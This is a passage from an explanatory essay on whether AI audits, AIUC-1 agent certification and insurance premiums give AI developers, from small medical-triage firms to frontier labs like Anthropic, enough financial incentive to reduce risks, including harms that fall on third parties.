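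LRQA names the software companies UiPath and Intercom and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs as early adopters. ElevenLabs, whose technology powers more than three million voice agents, obtained insurance for them after certification. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the company says the certificate let "leading insurers" offer AI-specific cover for the first time.

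Quarterly testing suits products that change every few weeks, and it is more frequent than the yearly visits behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But AIUC-1 covers an agent that a business sells or uses, so a certificate for a voice agent does not show whether the developer of the underlying model can protect its weights from theft. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits of the underlying models will provide this information and let insurers offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. AIUC would gain from this. Two of the paper's contributors work there, and the company has donated to AVERI, Brundage's institute.

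Nobody has published claims data comparing AIUC-1-certified agents with others, so the certification's effect on losses is unknown. If 2% of uncertified companies make a claim each year and certification halves that rate, a study would need to follow about 2,300 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Cyber insurance offers an encouraging but imperfect precedent for AI audits. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Few security measures are that effective, so part of the difference probably arises because careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls, but insurers can still use the figure to set premiums.

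### What a lower premium is worth

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $50 million loss that its insurance would cover. The expected loss is

0.02 × $50 million = $1 million a year

An insurer covering a 2% chance of a $50 million loss has to charge at least $1 million on average, plus its expenses and profit. If an audit and the repairs that follow it halve the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $500,000, so the premium can fall by at most about $500,000 unless the insurer also cuts its margin. It will probably fall by less. An insurer that thinks the audit has only a 50% chance of working, for example, would expect a 1.5% risk and could take off $250,000.

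The triage tool's developer has revenue of perhaps $20 million a year, so a saving of $500,000 would equal 2.5% of its annual revenue. The audit and repairs would pay for themselves if they cost $200,000 but not if they cost $600,000, though the developer might still want them at the higher price if hospitals refuse to buy an uninsured tool.

The same saving is almost negligible for a frontier developer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $500,000 every four minutes. Even if the insured loss were $1 billion, halving the 2% risk would save $10 million a year, less than an hour and a half of revenue. That would cover the fee for a demanding audit, but a developer would not hold back a model for a month to get it if each day's delay cost tens of millions.

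A company with $131 billion can also cover a $50 million loss itself, so it does not need this kind of policy. It might want cover for a disaster that could bankrupt it, but insurers are least willing to sell that because the losses could be enormous and there is no history from which to estimate the odds. Anthropic expects to invest at least $200 million a year with Accenture, far more than it would be likely to save on premiums, so it must have other reasons, such as its customers' trust or its stated mission.

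Insurers could have more influence on frontier developers if a law or government contract required developers to carry a large amount of insurance. An insurer with $5 billion at risk could afford to employ its own experts, and could refuse cover until the developer fixed a fault. Without such a requirement, the developer can decline to buy the insurance.

### Harms that fall on other people

All these channels depend on what investors, lenders and insurers stand to lose, which may be much less than the harm a model could do. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares but are not personally responsible for the company's debts.

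Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that its model will cause an accident costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Shareholders can lose at most $200 billion, so their expected loss is $200 million a year. Halving the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $100 million to shareholders. If the necessary audits, repairs and delays cost $300 million a year, society would gain from them, but shareholders who cared only about this investment would vote against them.

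Investors have little reason to act on harms that an audit reveals unless customers, courts or regulators make the company pay for them. Victims may be unable to recover their losses themselves. A patient may never learn that a triage tool scored them too low, and people deceived by AI-generated fraud may not be able to find out which model the criminals used.

A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose far more in a trillion-dollar AI accident than the value of its stake in one developer, so it has a financial reason to press for audits even if they would reduce that developer's profits. But a fund that presses for audits does the work itself and shares the benefit with every other fund, so many will wait for someone else to do it.

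Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with its stated purpose. Gadinis reports that a Delaware court confirmed this difference in July 2026, holding that directors of ordinary companies must focus solely on shareholders' wealth. Anthropic's directors could therefore approve the $300 million in the example even if it made the shares less valuable. But the law does not require them to hire an auditor or publish the findings.
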